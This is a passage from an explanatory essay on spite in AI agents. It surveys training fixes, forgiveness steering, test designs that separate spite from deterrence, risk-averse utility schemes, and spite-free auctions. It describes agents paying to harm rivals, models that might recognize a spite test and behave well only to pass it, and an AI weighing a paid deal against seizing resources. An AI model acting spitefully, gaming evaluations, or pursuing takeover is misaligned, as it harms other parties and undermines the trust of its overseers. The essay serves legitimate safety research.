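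In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), researchers let the instructions of language-model agents evolve. The agents ended up defecting when the researchers selected individuals, but stayed cooperative when they selected groups. The selection rule can therefore matter a great deal, but the experiment tested defection, which benefits the defector, and not harm that also hurts the agent inflicting it. Absolute scoring removes one reason to harm a rival at a loss, but it doesn't give agents a reason to be kind.

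It also has no effect in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, because selfish and spiteful agents behave the same way in them. Macé and colleagues would replace these games with tasks that teach the same skills, except where developers need them for safety methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other. They would also remove games like chicken. For this to reduce spite, at least some of the new tasks should let an agent harm a rival at a loss to itself, so that agents that do this score lower in training.

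Developers could also filter out demonstrations of pointless revenge, but it is hard to decide which revenge is pointless. If they removed every refusal of an unfair offer, the model would learn to accept anything. People's explanations of their revenge won't help much. According to a 2019 review quoted by Macé and colleagues, people say they punish to deter, but they set the size of a punishment more by whether it fits the offense than by whether it prevents another. It would be safer to sort by situation and remove cases where the avenger could not have affected anyone's later behavior.

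Another proposal is to search for situations that provoke an agent into conflict and penalize spiteful responses. This could catch a grim-trigger strategy that ordinary training never activates. The closest evidence comes from Sivachandran and Paleja's penalty on retaliation by pricing programs, but that penalty would discourage tit-for-tat as well as spite.

### Steering a model towards forgiveness

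Researchers can also change a model's behavior while it is running. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5-7B, a small language model. They had it answer the same questions both forgivingly and unforgivingly, recorded its internal activity, and took the average difference between the two. Adding a multiple of that difference while the model plays a game should make it more forgiving. Another language model rated how forgiving its answers sounded.

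The ratings rose in every game, but the choices became less forgiving in several. In one of these, a costly-punishment game, the other player has taken an extra $15 and the model can pay $5 to make that player lose $15. In a trust game after a betrayal, the steered model talked about rebuilding confidence and sent only about $30 of its $100. Without steering, it tended to express sympathy for the other player and discuss what it could gain by investing.

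The method can change behaviour. When Sun and Zhang steered the same model towards altruism, the amount it gave away in a one-sided sharing game rose from $15 to as much as $55. But they tested only one small model, in games without real repetition. Their result is a good reason to judge a remedy for spite by the agent's actions rather than its language.

### A test for spite

*neuralFOMO* (2025) gives an example that such a test would have to classify. Qwen-3-30B cooperated until its opponent made an aggressive move, then gave up four points to lower the opponent's score. The paper calls this spite, but if the model expected to play again, it may have been trying to deter another attack.

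*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) contains a game that researchers could adapt. Two players start with 100 points, and each can give the other 50, which the game doubles. After the model has given 50 and its partner has given nothing, the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the partner. By the price rule, it will do so if its spite coefficient is above 1/6. Its choice is weak evidence of its motive, though, because the instructions don't specify whether the players will meet again.

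A better test would repeat this choice while changing one condition at a time.

| Motive | They will meet again and the partner will know | They won't meet again | The partner can't learn of the harm | Harm costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful punishment | Punishes | Stops | Stops | Punishes until the cost exceeds the later benefit |
| Spite | Punishes | Continues | Continues | Does less harm as the price rises |
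| Copied habit of hitting back | Punishes | Continues | Continues | Hardly changes |
| Deterrent rule fixed in advance | Punishes | Continues | Continues if the partner could have foreseen it | Punishes up to the limit in the rule |

In these games, a rule of punishing to deter looks a lot like spite. To distinguish the two, researchers could tell the agent that its partner acted without knowing that punishment was possible. No rule could have deterred that partner, so an agent that still punished would be acting out of spite or habit.

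The price column can also measure how strong the spite is. If an agent secretly harms a partner it will never meet again, and will pay 1 to take away 3 but won't pay 2, its spite coefficient is between 0.25 and 0.4. *Outraged AI* (2025) also varies the price. Its participants could wipe out the earnings of someone who had divided 30 points unfairly, at a price ranging from 0 to 9 of their own 10 points. It concludes that language models put emotion before cost when they enforce fairness. But the participants were punishing on someone else's behalf, so this isn't direct evidence of how losers behave.

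Researchers can test for spite even when punishment is useful. Suppose a partner gained 2 units by cheating, and the agent knows that taking back 3 will prevent it from happening again. Researchers can let the agent choose between giving up 2 units to take 3 and giving up 2.5 to take 10. An agent that wants only deterrence chooses the first option. The second takes 7 more units from the partner for an extra 0.5, so an agent with a spite coefficient above 1/14 will prefer it.

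A model that recognizes the test can cheat by behaving as the first row of the table predicts. Telling it that its partner will never find out doesn't prevent this, because it may realize that the developers will. The experimenter was also an audience for Ma's students. An agent without spite could fail the test if it thinks it might meet the partner again.

Disguising the choice would help with the first problem. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) did this when testing attitudes to risk. They put some decisions inside a larger piece of work and had the model make others through a software tool. They wanted to catch models that had only learned the format of the questions, but the same disguises could make a test for spite harder to recognize. Passing would still be weaker evidence than failing, because a spiteful model has a reason to hide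 its spite. A model without spite has no obvious reason to accept a loss to harm another player secretly, unless it has misunderstood the game.

### Making agents averse to risk

Developers could instead leave an agent's spite unchanged and make the agent less willing to gamble when it is losing. The agent would also need a settlement worth keeping, because even a very cautious agent will gamble if it has nothing left to lose.

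Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes combining the two. Developers would train agents to get less and less additional value from money and other resources, and then pay them to cooperate. In its main example, an agent with wealth *w* in dollars has the utility

1 − e^(−0.01*w*).

The agent's utility can never exceed 1, however rich it becomes. Suppose it is losing, has nothing, and can take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning $1 million. A risk-neutral agent would want at least $100,000 to give up the gamble. For the agent with bounded utility, the gamble is worth about 0.1, and a sure payment of $11 is worth slightly more. If it thought there was only a 50 percent chance of receiving the money, a promise of $23 would be enough.

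Forethought applies the same calculation to an AI system with a 50 percent chance of seizing almost unlimited resources. If the system thinks there is a 51 percent chance that people will keep their promise, $394 is enough to make it cooperate. The system must think payment is more likely than a successful takeover, so the method fails against a system that is nearly certain to win.

Limiting what money is worth to an agent removes one reason to escalate, but it doesn't remove spite. An agent that pays $1 to destroy $3 of a rival's money takes no risk if the outcome is certain. And if the agent also values the rival's loss, the limit doesn't restrict what it would risk to cause that loss.

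This utility function may also make the agent easier to exploit. The agent would pay up to about $212 to remove a 5 percent chance of losing $500, though that risk costs it only $25 on average. A rival with a slightly believable threat could take much more from this agent than from a risk-neutral one. Forethought considers a different danger, bribes from outsiders. If the agent thinks an outsider's promise has at most a 50 percent chance of being kept, it will prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to any bribe. But that distrust doesn't protect it from threats, which don't require the agent to trust anyone.

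Developers can train models only on small gambles, but the dangerous gambles have enormous stakes. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on low stakes and tested it on astronomically high ones. The model chose the safe option 2.45 percent of the time before training, about 65 percent after learning from examples of risk-averse answers, and 46 percent after learning from pairs of better and worse answers. Even the more effective method left at least a third of the choices unsafe.

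Dhoot and colleagues wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if they had always been given it. Both Gemma models nearly matched a copy that was given the description, while both Qwen models improved much less. The larger Gemma model became too cautious, refusing favorable gambles close to the point of indifference. All four models also came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly. If that preference carried over to repeated games, it would weaken deterrence, which depends on patience.

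Some recent models are slightly averse to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5 percent of a gamble's average value to avoid the risk when the stakes are low, and about 15 percent when they are $10 million. Forethought has much stronger risk aversion in mind. An agent with the utility function it uses as an example would accept about $70 in place of a 50 percent chance of $10 million.

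In an online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a reader objected that a very cautious agent with hidden goals might never risk accepting a deal. A co-author said in the same discussion that they weren't confident risk aversion would carry over to very different situations in a badly misaligned system, but thought the chance was high enough to make it worth pursuing as one line of defense.

### Rules that make spite ineffective

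Whoever writes the rules can sometimes remove the opportunity for spite. In Israel's 2020 auction of 5G frequencies, the telephone company Cellcom paid 30 percent more than its competitor Pelephone for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive complained that the other bidders had chosen to hurt the company. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* uses this case to study which auctions would prevent spiteful bidding.

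It defines a *spite-free Nash equilibrium* as a set of bids in which no player, by changing only its own bid, could do either of two things:

- raise its own payoff
- keep its own payoff the same and lower someone else's without raising anyone's.

The second-price auction fails this test when players bid their true values, because a loser can still push up the winner's price for free.

The paper proves that, for a single item, only one kind of sale passes its test if players are to bid truthfully and never lose by taking part. The seller puts the players in a fixed order and sets a price for each in advance. The first player willing to pay its price gets the item. No bid can change another player's price, so an agent doesn't need a reputation for retaliation to stop others from raising what it pays.

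But the item may not go to the player who values it most. If both prices are 600 and the player who values the item at 700 comes first, she gets it even though her rival values it at 800. The paper shows that a spite-free sale can't treat all players alike, or guarantee that no loser has outbid the winner, unless it never sells the item.

The loss shrinks as the number of players grows. If each player's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the best prices for two players are 0.625 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The seller then earns 0.39 on average, but 31 percent of the time nobody buys. With ten players and the best prices, the seller earns about 0.74 on average.

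These rules work only against players who won't pay to do harm. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* argues that most companies won't, because shareholders don't want to lose money just to hurt a competitor more. But suppose the price is 600 for both players, and the first player values the item at 500 while her rival values it at 800. If she buys it, she loses 100 and deprives him of a profit of 200. She will do so if her spite coefficient is above 1/3.
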